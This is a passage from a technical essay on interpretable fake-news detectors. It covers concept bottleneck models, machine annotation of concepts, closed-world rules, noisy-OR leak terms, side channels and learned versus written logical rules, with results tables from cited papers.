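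Many designers now avoid human annotation by asking a vision-language model whether each state is present in each training image. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such annotations with human ones on three sets of images. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
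|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 states | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| Celebrity faces, 39 states | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Computer-generated objects, 42 states | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The results on the computer-generated objects are the most surprising, because the states there are simple colours, shapes and sizes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the images look too different from the photographs the models were trained on.

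Models sometimes predicted labels well despite poor states. On the computer-generated objects, a bottleneck model trained on CLIP's annotations scored 0.96 for its labels but 0.31 for its states, where 1 is perfect. The same kind of model trained on human annotations scored 0.99 for both.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how this can happen. They studied models that take the features of an existing network, compute states from them, and then train a classifier to predict the label from the states. Their images showed single objects such as a red striped square, in 36 classes, so they knew both the true states and the true rule. After training, they replaced the learned classifier with the true rule:

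| How the states were trained | States correct | Labels correct, learned classifier | Labels correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True annotations, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True annotations, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True annotations with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Annotated by CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Annotated by DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
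| Annotated by Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier got nearly every label right in all six cases because it could adapt to whatever the states contained. The true rule assumes that the states have their intended meanings. With Grounding DINO's annotations, the rule did barely better than chance (about 3%), even though 85% of the states were correct. Grounding DINO often failed to detect states that were present, but since most states are absent from any one image, a model can be right about most of them by marking nearly everything absent.

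The second row of the table covers auxiliary data, a different set of images already annotated with the right states. In these experiments, the annotations were perfect, but "striped" looked different in the abstract training patterns than on the objects. Designers can check for this problem without new annotations by training a simple classifier to tell the auxiliary images from the target images. The more easily it succeeds, the less they should trust the states. This measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors in the experiments. The same check would suit a detector trained on homemade fakes.

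Random errors did little harm, even when they affected a quarter of the annotations, because they cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors do not. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the machine's annotation of a state, $c(x)$ its true value and $f(x)$ the network's features for image $x$. For the standard losses, training on the machine's annotations leads to the same states as training on the true ones if

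$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

which means that the features must not help to predict the errors. If a vision-language model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the features that represent water predict its errors, and the "boat" state partly comes to mean water. A model that called every blurry picture "manipulated" would do the same to NSLM's first state.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking annotators by how strongly their errors correlate with the features. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but its states did by far the worst under the true rule. The differences in correlation are tiny, and the ranking does not account for how often each annotator is wrong or in which direction, so it is not enough on its own for choosing an annotator.

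All of these annotators are small by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of their cost. A current frontier model would surely do better on colours and shapes, and could probably judge whether a picture matches its text. But like people, it would often need outside evidence, such as a reverse image search, to recognise borrowed or carefully altered pictures. Designers would also need people to establish the correct annotations for a sample of posts, since they cannot tell whether the annotator's errors are random without knowing which annotations are wrong.

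## What happens when no listed state fits the case?

Even states with exactly their intended meanings cannot explain a case that the list leaves out. Under NSLM's rule, a post is fake if it has any of three states and real if it has none of them. The first part holds even if there are other ways to fake a post, but the second holds only if there are no other ways. The second part therefore relies on what logicians call a *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything missing from the list as if it did not exist.

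Dong and colleagues base the rule on their observation that fake news "typically" involves at least one deceptive pattern, but the formula allows no exceptions. They expect deceptive practices to evolve, and plan to extend NSLM with a module that combines its inputs in new ways to detect new patterns.

### What a model does with an unlisted fake

If a model infers the three states correctly and follows the rule, it labels a fake post "real" when the post's fault is not one of the listed states. To label that post "fake", the model has to report a fault that the post does not have or output a label that the reported states do not support.

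Only outside knowledge can reveal the fault in NSLM's mathematics-textbook post, and the model misses it. No state is active, and the model labels the post "real". Dong and colleagues suspect that keeping the label consistent with the states led to this error. If so, the consistency rule worked as intended, but the model still gave a wrong label and an explanation that agreed with it.

A false reason is harder to notice because the label is right. MGCA, a detector that Guo and colleagues trained on annotated types of fakery, correctly labelled a post about an Iranian missile attack in Pakistan as fake. It gave the reason as a mismatch between the people or things in the text and those in the picture, apparently because it could not find the "terrorists". The post was actually fake because the photograph came from an earlier year. MGCA's list included the correct type, but a reader would see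 the same correct label and false reason if that type had been missing. The mistake was discovered only because people had annotated the type of fakery.

NSLM's label for the post about the Boston explosion is unsupported because NSLM failed to infer "image repurposing", a listed state that fits the post well. A reader cannot tell from the output alone whether the list lacks a fitting state or the model failed to infer one.

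### How many fakes does the list cover?

The best evidence comes from AMG, a dataset that 17 annotators labelled for Guo and colleagues using fact-checkers' articles. The annotators worked in a fixed order, first checking for a fabricated picture or one that proves nothing, then comparing the picture with the text for mismatched entities, events and times. If they found none of these problems, they chose "None of the above".

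Guo and colleagues cite NSLM but do not relate their five types to its states, so the last column below is an interpretation, not a finding of either paper.

| Type in AMG | What is wrong | Fake posts | Nearest NSLM state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image fabrication | The picture is altered, AI-generated or a mock-up of a website or tweet | 434 | Manipulation |
| Non-evidential image | The picture contains only text and proves nothing | 295 | None |
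| Entity inconsistency | The text names people or things that the picture does not show | 133 | Inconsistency |
| Event inconsistency | The entities match, but the text misdescribes the event | 667 | Inconsistency |
| Time inconsistency | A genuine picture of a past event appears as recent | 475 | Repurposing |

Event inconsistency and repurposing overlap, since a reused picture often shows a different event. The overlap does not affect coverage, because NSLM has a state for each.

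NSLM has no state for the 295 posts with a non-evidential image. A picture of text can be unaltered, match the post word for word and never have appeared anywhere else. All three states are then absent, and the rule labels the post real. Adding "non-evidential image" as a fourth state would not be a safe fix, because a true post can also carry a picture of text, such as an official notice. The picture makes the post suspicious, but the post is presumably fake because its text is false, and NSLM has no state for false text.

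Roughly 60 more posts, about 3%, did not fit exactly one of the five types, and Guo and colleagues removed them. They take the small number as a sign that their types cover almost all fake news. One of the removed posts said that drinking magnesium citrate kills the coronavirus, which is false whatever picture accompanies it. Another fitted two types because it both misidentified a woman in a photograph as Melinda Gates and gave the wrong date. NSLM could report two states for such a post, so not all 60 are evidence that its list is missing a type.

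Under this mapping, NSLM's three states could account for between 83% and 86% of the roughly 2,064 fake posts that Guo and colleagues started with. Label accuracy would still be high despite this gap. The final dataset has 2,004 fake posts and 3,018 real ones. If NSLM inferred every state correctly and no real post had an active state, its rule would label 94% of posts correctly but miss about one in seven fake posts.

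These figures apply to posts that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Guo and colleagues started from the websites Snopes and Check Your Fact, kept only posts with relevant images or videos, removed near-duplicates, and restricted the set to public figures and public events. Fact-checkers probably favour claims they can settle, and it is easier to expose a doctored photograph by finding the original than to settle a dispute about a school curriculum. Coverage could therefore be lower on an ordinary news feed. With the 60 posts removed, AMG also contains no fakes outside the five types, so it can't be used to test how a detector would handle one.

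NSLM's test data could provide a second estimate. *r/Fakeddit* (2019) sorts posts into six classes as well as into real and fake, but Dong and colleagues used only the two-way labels.

### A term for unlisted causes

Designers of medical diagnosis networks have long had the same problem, because a symptom can come from a disease the network omits. Many use the *noisy-OR* model, in which each cause that is present produces the effect with a certain probability, independently of the others. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (posted online in 2013) observes that such a network "is never complete" and recommends including a base rate for "all other causes".

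For fake news, let $q_k$ be the probability that state $k$ is present, $p_k$ the probability that this state makes a post fake, and $p_0$ the base rate for unlisted causes. Then

$$p(\text{Fake}) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_k (1 - p_k\, q_k)$$

NSLM's soft rule is the special case with $p_0 = 0$ and every $p_k = 1$. A lower $p_k$ for repurposing would allow for true stories illustrated with file photographs.

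Researchers call $p_0$ the *leak probability*, a term unrelated to leakage. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) defines it as the probability that the effect is present when all the listed causes are absent. In AMG, under the same assumptions as before, 3,018 real posts and 295 fake ones have no listed fault, so $p_0$ would be 295 / 3,313, or about 0.09. This value depends on the ratio of real to fake posts, which Guo and colleagues deliberately set at about 1.5 to 1.

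With $p_0 = 0.09$ and every $p_k = 1$, the probability that the post with state probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is fake rises from 0.78 to 0.80. For a post whose three states are certainly absent, the probability rises from 0 to 0.09. The textbook post would still get the label "real", but without the false certainty.

The term could do more good in training. Suppose a post has the label "fake", and the model gives manipulation and inconsistency a probability of 5% each and repurposing 2%. Without the term, at least one of the three must be responsible, so the label raises the probability of manipulation to 43%. With the term, it rises only to 26%, and the probability of an unlisted cause is 46%. Training then puts less pressure on the model to assign high probabilities to faults that are not there. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) likewise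 includes such a term so that unlisted causes can explain an effect.

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, give every "or" in their network a learned term of this kind. They interpret the term as a measure of how much relevant information the input lacks. If the term reaches 1, the "or" is always true, regardless of the listed causes.

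According to *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013), such a term can *enforce* the closed-world assumption. Once "everything else" is on the list, the list is complete by definition. But the new entry doesn't explain how somebody faked the post. A constant $p_0$ is also the same for every post, so it cannot pick out the textbook post as suspicious. Making it vary requires a network that takes the post as input and outputs a suspicion that isn't tied to any named state.

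### "Others", abstention and longer lists

GE-NSLM's fourth state, "Others", is a suspicion of this sort. If it is trained only on labels, it could account for every fake post by itself. AMG's annotators chose "None of the above" only after checking the five named types. A model could learn to do the same from annotated examples, but posts in this category, such as a false health claim and a photograph with two wrong details, have little in common for it to learn. Ruling out "Others" is also a very strong claim, because it means that nothing else is wrong with the post, which a reverse image search cannot establish.

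A model could instead *abstain*, or give no label, when there is no adequate reason for one. The simplest way is to keep only the half of the rule that does not need a complete list. The model then labels a post fake if any state is active, and otherwise reports "no listed fault found". Every label has a reason, but the model never labels a post real. Even with perfect states, it would label only 1,709 of AMG's 5,022 posts.

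A milder policy is to abstain only when the output label differs from the rule-derived label. NSLM would then pass the Boston post to a person, but not the textbook post, whose label and states agreed.

Adding more states covers more cases, but each new state needs its own evidence, and more types are harder to tell apart. Although MGCA was trained on annotated types, it was much worse at naming them than at detecting fakes. It got 83.2% of the real-or-fake labels right, compared with 73.9% on the six-way task (the five types plus "real"), where its F1 score was only 56.7.

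States that cover more cases also tend to give less information about each one. "The text is false" would cover the textbook, the magnesium citrate and most other fakes, but it adds little to the label "fake".

### Adding a side channel

Designers of bottleneck models often keep the list of states short and add a *side channel*, a deliberate bypass that carries information the listed states lack. LOREN and NSLM have bypasses too. The table shows the percentage of correct labels with and without a side channel. The clothing results come from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), and the animal and bird results come from *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). The "true states" column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that receives the correct value of every listed state.

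| Images | States listed | True states | No side channel | Side channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 8 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Clothing | 11 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Animals | 9 of 85 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Animals | all 85 | 100 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 84.9 | 49.0 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| Birds | all 112 | 100 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 68.6 |

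The side channel adds less than one percentage point when the list of states is complete. When the list is incomplete, it adds between 19 and 35 points and brings the models to about the level of an ordinary network or above it. For example, the state "tops" in the shorter clothing list fits T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so no rule can tell them apart from that state alone, however accurately the model infers it.

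Missing states account for only part of the lost accuracy on the birds. The 22 remaining attributes would allow 84.9% accuracy if the model knew their true values, but without a side channel it reached only 49.0%. Much of that gap must come from errors in inferring the attributes, and the side channel also makes up for some of these errors.

Leaving out the side channel does not guarantee a strict bottleneck either. A soft bottleneck with the same eight clothing states and no side channel reached 91.2% accuracy, above the 60% that the states alone can support. Kalampalikis and colleagues attribute the excess to leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage under certain conditions, but a reader who sees only "tops" still cannot tell why the model chose "pullover".

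### What the side channel does to the explanation

The accuracy gained from a side channel limits how much the states can explain. If a model gets 92.4% of labels right with its side channel and at most 60% from the states alone, removing the channel must change at least 32.4% of its labels. No training method can avoid this if the states do not leak.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how many labels survive such a removal. They replace the content of the side channel with a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, and run the model again. With $y_x$ for the usual label of input $x$ and $\bar y_x$ for the label without the channel's information, the *sidechannel independence score* is

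$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{y_x = \bar y_x\}\big]$$

A score of 1 means the side channel never changes a label. This score comes from changing what the label network receives, unlike the agreement between NSLM's states and its output. The same test would also work for NSLM if the real text and image vectors were replaced with average ones.

Models trained only for accuracy got low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the states were sufficient. Training for accuracy evidently does not limit the side channel to cases that the list misses. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the channel. With a flexible label network, the penalty made the channel unnecessary for adding digits. On photographs of celebrities, where the states are not sufficient, the most accurate linear model got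 84.75% of labels right with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted the model's largest weights for the label "young" from unnamed numbers to states such as grey hair.

The penalty was much less effective when the label network was too simple for the task. A linear network cannot add digits from yes/no states for each digit, so the model was accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. A fixed logical rule could create the same problem if it is wrong, because the side channel would then have to correct the rule as well as supply information missing from the listed states.

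Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler method, switching off the whole side channel at random during training. They estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the states, and recommend keeping it above one half. When they switched the channel off 80% of the time, a bird model with only about a tenth of its attributes stayed above this threshold. One half is a lenient standard for an explanation, since almost half of the predictive power may come from unnamed numbers. More encouragingly, their clothing model's side channel varied most for garments that the states cannot separate, such as shirts and T-shirts, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the states identify.

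A side channel can also make human corrections nearly useless. Marcou and colleagues gave a bird classifier with 22 attributes a side channel of 500 variables, and correcting the attributes then barely changed its accuracy. Corrections did affect accuracy when training also penalised wrong labels after correction. Their model links the attributes to the side channel through a joint normal distribution, so correcting an attribute also updates the unnamed variables. With a side channel of 20 variables and every attribute corrected, it classified more than 90% of the birds correctly. The true attributes alone allow only 84.9%, so the extra accuracy comes from side-channel variables that nobody can yet interpret.

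Designers therefore must choose between a strict list, which limits accuracy to what the states can support, and an open channel, which leaves some labels without a stated reason. They can at least identify those labels for readers by running the model on each post with and without the channel. If the two labels match, the active states can serve as the explanation. If they differ, designers can report that the post is probably fake but that no listed fault accounts for it. The textbook post might well be labeled "real" both times and so pass this check too.

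## Should people write the rules, or should the model learn them?

Before training anything, designers can count the shortcuts a written rule allows and look for posts it gets wrong. The rule "a post is fake if it has at least one of three faults" also commits them to a meaning of "fake", which a critic can dispute with a counterexample. A learned rule doesn't commit them to a meaning, because it only summarises how states and labels went together in the training data. And if nobody has annotated the states, as in LOREN and NSLM, labels can train them mainly through the written rule.

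Experts often don't know the rule. Anyone can list the pairs of digits that add up to 8, but few ornithologists could define 200 species by about a hundred yes/no attributes. The rules that experts can write tend to have exceptions, and training then distorts the states to fit the rule, as when it pushes NSLM to report a fault that isn't there. A learned rule could give posts with no listed fault a moderate probability of being fake, without distorting the states.

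### A formula read off a trained network

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary neural network to predict the label from named states. They penalise large weights during training and prune the inputs that matter least, which keeps the eventual formula short. To extract the formula, they run the trained network on the data and round every input and output to 0 or 1. They then join the state values within each distinct row that has output 1 with "and", and join those rows with "or".

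If such a network learned NSLM's rule, there would be up to seven "fake" rows, and the formula would simplify to "manipulation or inconsistency or repurposing". But if no post in the data had all three faults, the row for that combination would be missing, and the formula would label such a post real regardless of the network's prediction.

One of their networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using ten states for the digits 0 to 9. Its formula was

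$$\text{even} \iff \neg\text{one} \land \neg\text{three} \land \neg\text{five} \land \neg\text{seven} \land \neg\text{nine}$$

This is correct for any image of a single digit, though it would also make a blank image even. Another network predicted which intensive-care patients would die within 28 days:

$$\text{death} \iff \text{stroke} \land \text{high age} \land \neg\text{atrial fibrillation}$$

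Nobody should take this as medicine, since many patients die without a stroke. It is a compressed description of the network's behaviour, and the last column of the table shows how often formula and network gave the same label:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Formula's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Electoral democracy | 90.4% | 88.2% | 94.7% |
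| Even or odd digits | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.2% |

The accuracy scores for models and for formulas don't seem to be comparable. On the survival task, decision trees score 77.5% as models and 69.2% as formulas, even though a tree's formula and its predictions always agree. The rate of agreement between the formula and the network is a safer figure. For about one patient in nine, the formula does not give the network's label.

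Explanations from a network of this kind do not always match its predictions, although Ciravegna and colleagues write that they match perfectly. The network works with numbers between 0 and 1, while the formula uses rounded values and may leave out rare rows to stay readable. Ciravegna and colleagues measured only 51.6% agreement on the survival task for the variant they rate as the most interpretable, which gives every neuron its own formula.

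The printed formula therefore approximates whatever produced the label. Designers could make the formula the real rule by discarding the network and classifying with it alone, much as LOREN's designers could have output the rule-derived label.

### One rule chosen from a memory

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) train the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) on annotated states. During training, CMR also learns rules for each label and stores them in a memory, which has room for 3 to 20 rules per label in most of the experiments. Each rule specifies whether each state must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. CMR computes the label by evaluating these rules, so it needs no separate formula.

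For a new case, one network infers the states. A second network, the *selector*, receives features of the input and gives each rule $s$ a probability. The model then evaluates the rules and averages the results:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_i e_{s,i}$$

Here $e_{s,i}$ is 1 if state $i$ is irrelevant to rule $s$. If the rule requires the state to be present, $e_{s,i}$ is the state's probability, and if the rule requires it to be absent, $e_{s,i}$ is one minus that probability.

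Suppose the memory contains "fake if manipulated" and "fake if repurposed", and a post has only a manipulated image. If the selector gives the first rule a probability of 0.9, the post is fake with probability 0.9. If it gives that probability to the second rule instead, the post is fake with probability 0.1, even though the states are the same.

CMR learned from restaurant reviews that a review is negative if neither the food, the ambience nor the noise level is good. It got 85.1% of these labels right, compared with 83.8% for the best bottleneck model and 88.7% for an ordinary network. In two tasks with known rules, it found all the rules in every run. People can also add rules during training. In one experiment, CMR had room for only nine rules per sum, although ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and it learned some wrong rules. After Debot and colleagues added a few correct rules by hand,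 the learned rules also converged on correct ones.

Because the whole memory is visible, engineers can prove that CMR has certain properties before anyone uses it. They assume only that the selector picks exactly one rule, then check whether a property holds whichever rule it picks. For photographs of celebrities, this method showed that the model never predicts wavy hair for a person it has inferred to be bald, because every usable rule for wavy hair requires "bald" to be absent. Such proofs cover only the states the model infers.

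The same method shows how much the selector weakens a rule. With the three rules "fake if manipulated", "fake if inconsistent" and "fake if repurposed", engineers can prove that a post with no active state is always real, but not that a manipulated post is always fake, because the selector might choose the repurposing rule. An active manipulation state is therefore a sufficient reason for the label only together with the selector's choice of rule, and nobody can read the reasons for that choice.

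In the extreme case, the selector can produce any label regardless of the states. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for this: one that is always satisfied, one that requires every state to be present and one that requires every state to be absent. To output "no", the selector picks whichever of the last two the states violate. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector would then be a mere proxy for the label.

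Their remedy is to reward rules that resemble the cases they apply to. For each state, a rule scores 1 if it includes the state's true value, 0.5 if it omits the state and 0 if it includes the wrong value. The reward is the product of these scores. For a post with only a manipulated image, the rule "manipulated, not inconsistent and not repurposed" gets a reward of 1, "manipulated" gets 0.25 and "always fake" gets 0.125. But the reward applies only to cases where the label is present. For a real post, any rule that doesn't hold gives the right answer, so the printed rule may have little to do with the post.

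Information missing from the states can still reach the label through the selector. In one test, Debot and colleagues removed the states for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task. The pairs 0 + 8 and 1 + 8 then have identical states, so a model that used only the states could get at most about 82% of the sums right if all digits are equally common. CMR got 94.7%. It can give 8 for the first pair and 9 for the second while its explanations list the same states. The selector is a narrower bypass than NSLM's because it can only choose among rules that people can inspect.

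### Rules among the states

CMR explains the label in terms of the states, but a neural network infers the states themselves. CMR's successor, H-CMR, described in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), also learns rules that define some states in terms of others. A network infers a few *source states* directly from the input, along with a list of unnamed numbers that describe the input. Every other state has its own memory of rules. The model works through these states in a learned order, which prevents circular definitions. For each state, a selector uses the unnamed numbers and the states that appear in its rules to choose one rule, which the model then evaluates.

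One rule it learned from photographs of birds was

$$\text{black throat} \leftarrow \neg\,\text{yellow throat}$$

Taken literally, the rule that a throat is black if it is not yellow is false, since plenty of birds have white throats. It gives correct results only if the selector chooses it for birds with black throats and another rule for the rest. Debot and colleagues accept such rules because only the selected rule has to give the right answer. But "the throat is black because it is not yellow" is a poor explanation, and the information that distinguished black from white must have come from outside the rule.

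Two rules are enough here to make the logic irrelevant. If a state's memory contains "A" and "not A", one of them is true and the other false for any input, so a selector with access to A can produce either value by choosing between them. As in CMR, the printed rule is part of the computation, but the selector may have mostly determined the result.

The rules among states are more useful for corrections. When a person corrects one state, this can change both which rule the model selects for a dependent state and the result of that rule. In the experiments, corrections improved the remaining states far more than they did in a network that infers each state separately, although the two models had similar accuracy before any correction.

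Results from H-CMR also support having people write the rules. In a task with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues supplied rules that defined 18 states in terms of 10 others. The model then stayed accurate with far fewer annotations, because an annotation for one of the 18 also trained the states used to define it.

### When both the states and the rules can be wrong

CMR and H-CMR learn their rules over annotated states. Without those annotations, a model has to learn both the states and the rules from the class labels, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Bortolotti et al. call this a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

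In one example, a model receives two digits and has to determine whether their sum is odd. The training data contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. The model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. The result is 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third, so the model classifies every training pair correctly without having learned to recognize individual digits or add them. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1, and the model's answer is wrong.

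Let $g$ be the true states, $\alpha(g)$ the states the model infers, $\beta$ the rule it learns and $\beta^*$ the true rule. A pair of states and rule fits the labels if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}$$

Only $\alpha$ can be wrong when the rule is fixed, but when the rule is learned, $\beta$ can also change to fit a wrong $\alpha$. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti et al. count 64 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 100,000 with the rule learned.

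They do not count every deviation as a mistake. A model may list the states in a different order or exchange "present" and "absent", provided that its rule makes the matching change. They prove that a model must have learned the intended pair, up to such changes, under these conditions:

- Each input determines its true states, and the true states determine the label.
- No joint shortcut with definite state values fits the training data.
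- The model fits the labels as well as possible.
- The model cannot raise its confidence in a label by dividing probability between two combinations of states that lead to different labels.

Fake news detection does not meet the first condition for NSLM's three states, just as it did not with fixed rules. Even where the guarantee holds, someone has to work out after training which output corresponds to which state.

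In the experiments, a bottleneck model without annotated states learned to add two digits, a task that has no joint shortcuts, with F1 scores of 0.98 for the labels, 0.99 for the states and 1.00 for the rule. When the label was only whether the sum was odd or even, the scores fell to 0.90 for the labels, 0.09 for the states and 0.54 for the rule, which is about what guessing the rule would give.

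DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start, scored 0.99 for the labels and 0.43 for the states on the same task. Of five models that learned their rules, one did about as well on the states, scoring 0.49, and the others scored between 0.07 and 0.30. A correct written rule therefore seems to help, but it doesn't ensure that a model gets the states right.

Bortolotti et al. also trained the bottleneck model on the three kinds of pair from their example and tested it on the missing kind. Some versions had annotated states, and some received the true states with their labels as direct training for the rule:

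| Annotated states | Direct training for the rule | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, as expected from a model that subtracts. Annotating the states was not enough either, because the learned rule could still be wrong for combinations absent from training. Correlated states cause a similar problem. If every repurposed picture in the data also failed to match its text, a learned rule could include either fault and omit the other.

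Reconstruction, contrastive training and a penalty that spreads predictions over more states did not improve the states or the rule, even when combined. Contrastive training did, however, stop the model from merging different digits.

Whether to write or learn the rule therefore depends largely on the annotations. If the states are annotated and the data is varied, it is reasonable to have the model learn the rule, which people can then inspect and correct. If the data has only class labels, a written rule is usually better, even if it has exceptions, because without one very little makes the states match their predefined meanings.

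### A learned clause against NSLM's fixed rule

*Interpretable Multimodal Misinformation Detection with Logic Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2023) introduced LogicDM, a detector of fake posts that learns its logic from labels alone. LogicDM builds a new *clause*, or if-then rule, for every post. Its designers thought the relations between text and images were too varied to define in advance.

LogicDM considers five kinds of evidence: a word, a patch of the image, a pair of words, a pair of patches, and a word with a patch. It selects the five most important items of each kind and computes how strongly each one indicates a given label. In the standard setting, the two most relevant of these 25 statements form the clause, and the product of their truth values is the label's score. The model scores "rumour" and "not a rumour" this way and outputs the label with the higher score.

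For one Weibo post, the clause amounted to "'a city' indicates a rumour and 'my baby' indicates a rumour, so the post is a rumour." Unlike NSLM's rule, this clause did produce the label. But each statement already contains the label it is meant to explain, so the clause does more to highlight words than to give a reason. The numbers representing "my baby" also include information from the image, because the model mixes the words and image patches before it builds the clause. The model also has no fixed set of rules, so people can't check them in advance as they can with CMR.

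Dong and colleagues ran LogicDM's code on their own data and compared its accuracy with NSLM's:

| Model | Rule | Fakeddit | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicDM | Learned for each post | 0.873 | 0.852 |
| NSLM | Written in advance | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| CMC | None | 0.909 | 0.875 |

NSLM's lead of three to five percentage points over LogicDM cannot be attributed to written rules alone, because the models differ in other ways. NSLM also receives reverse image search results and the picture's frequency features, and the two models use different text networks. LogicDM's clause determines its label, while NSLM's label comes from a neural network with a bypass, and the rule only influences training. CMC, a detector with no logical rules, beats LogicDM on both datasets, so the gap may arise because LogicDM has to derive its label from two short statements.

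LogicDM's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage on Fakeddit. Liu and colleagues developed it on other datasets and found that the best value of one setting was 10 for Twitter and 15 for Weibo.

A fair test would compare a written rule with a learned one in the same model, changing only the rule. Both versions would use the same inputs and the same three states, with those states annotated for part of the data and the bypass removed.
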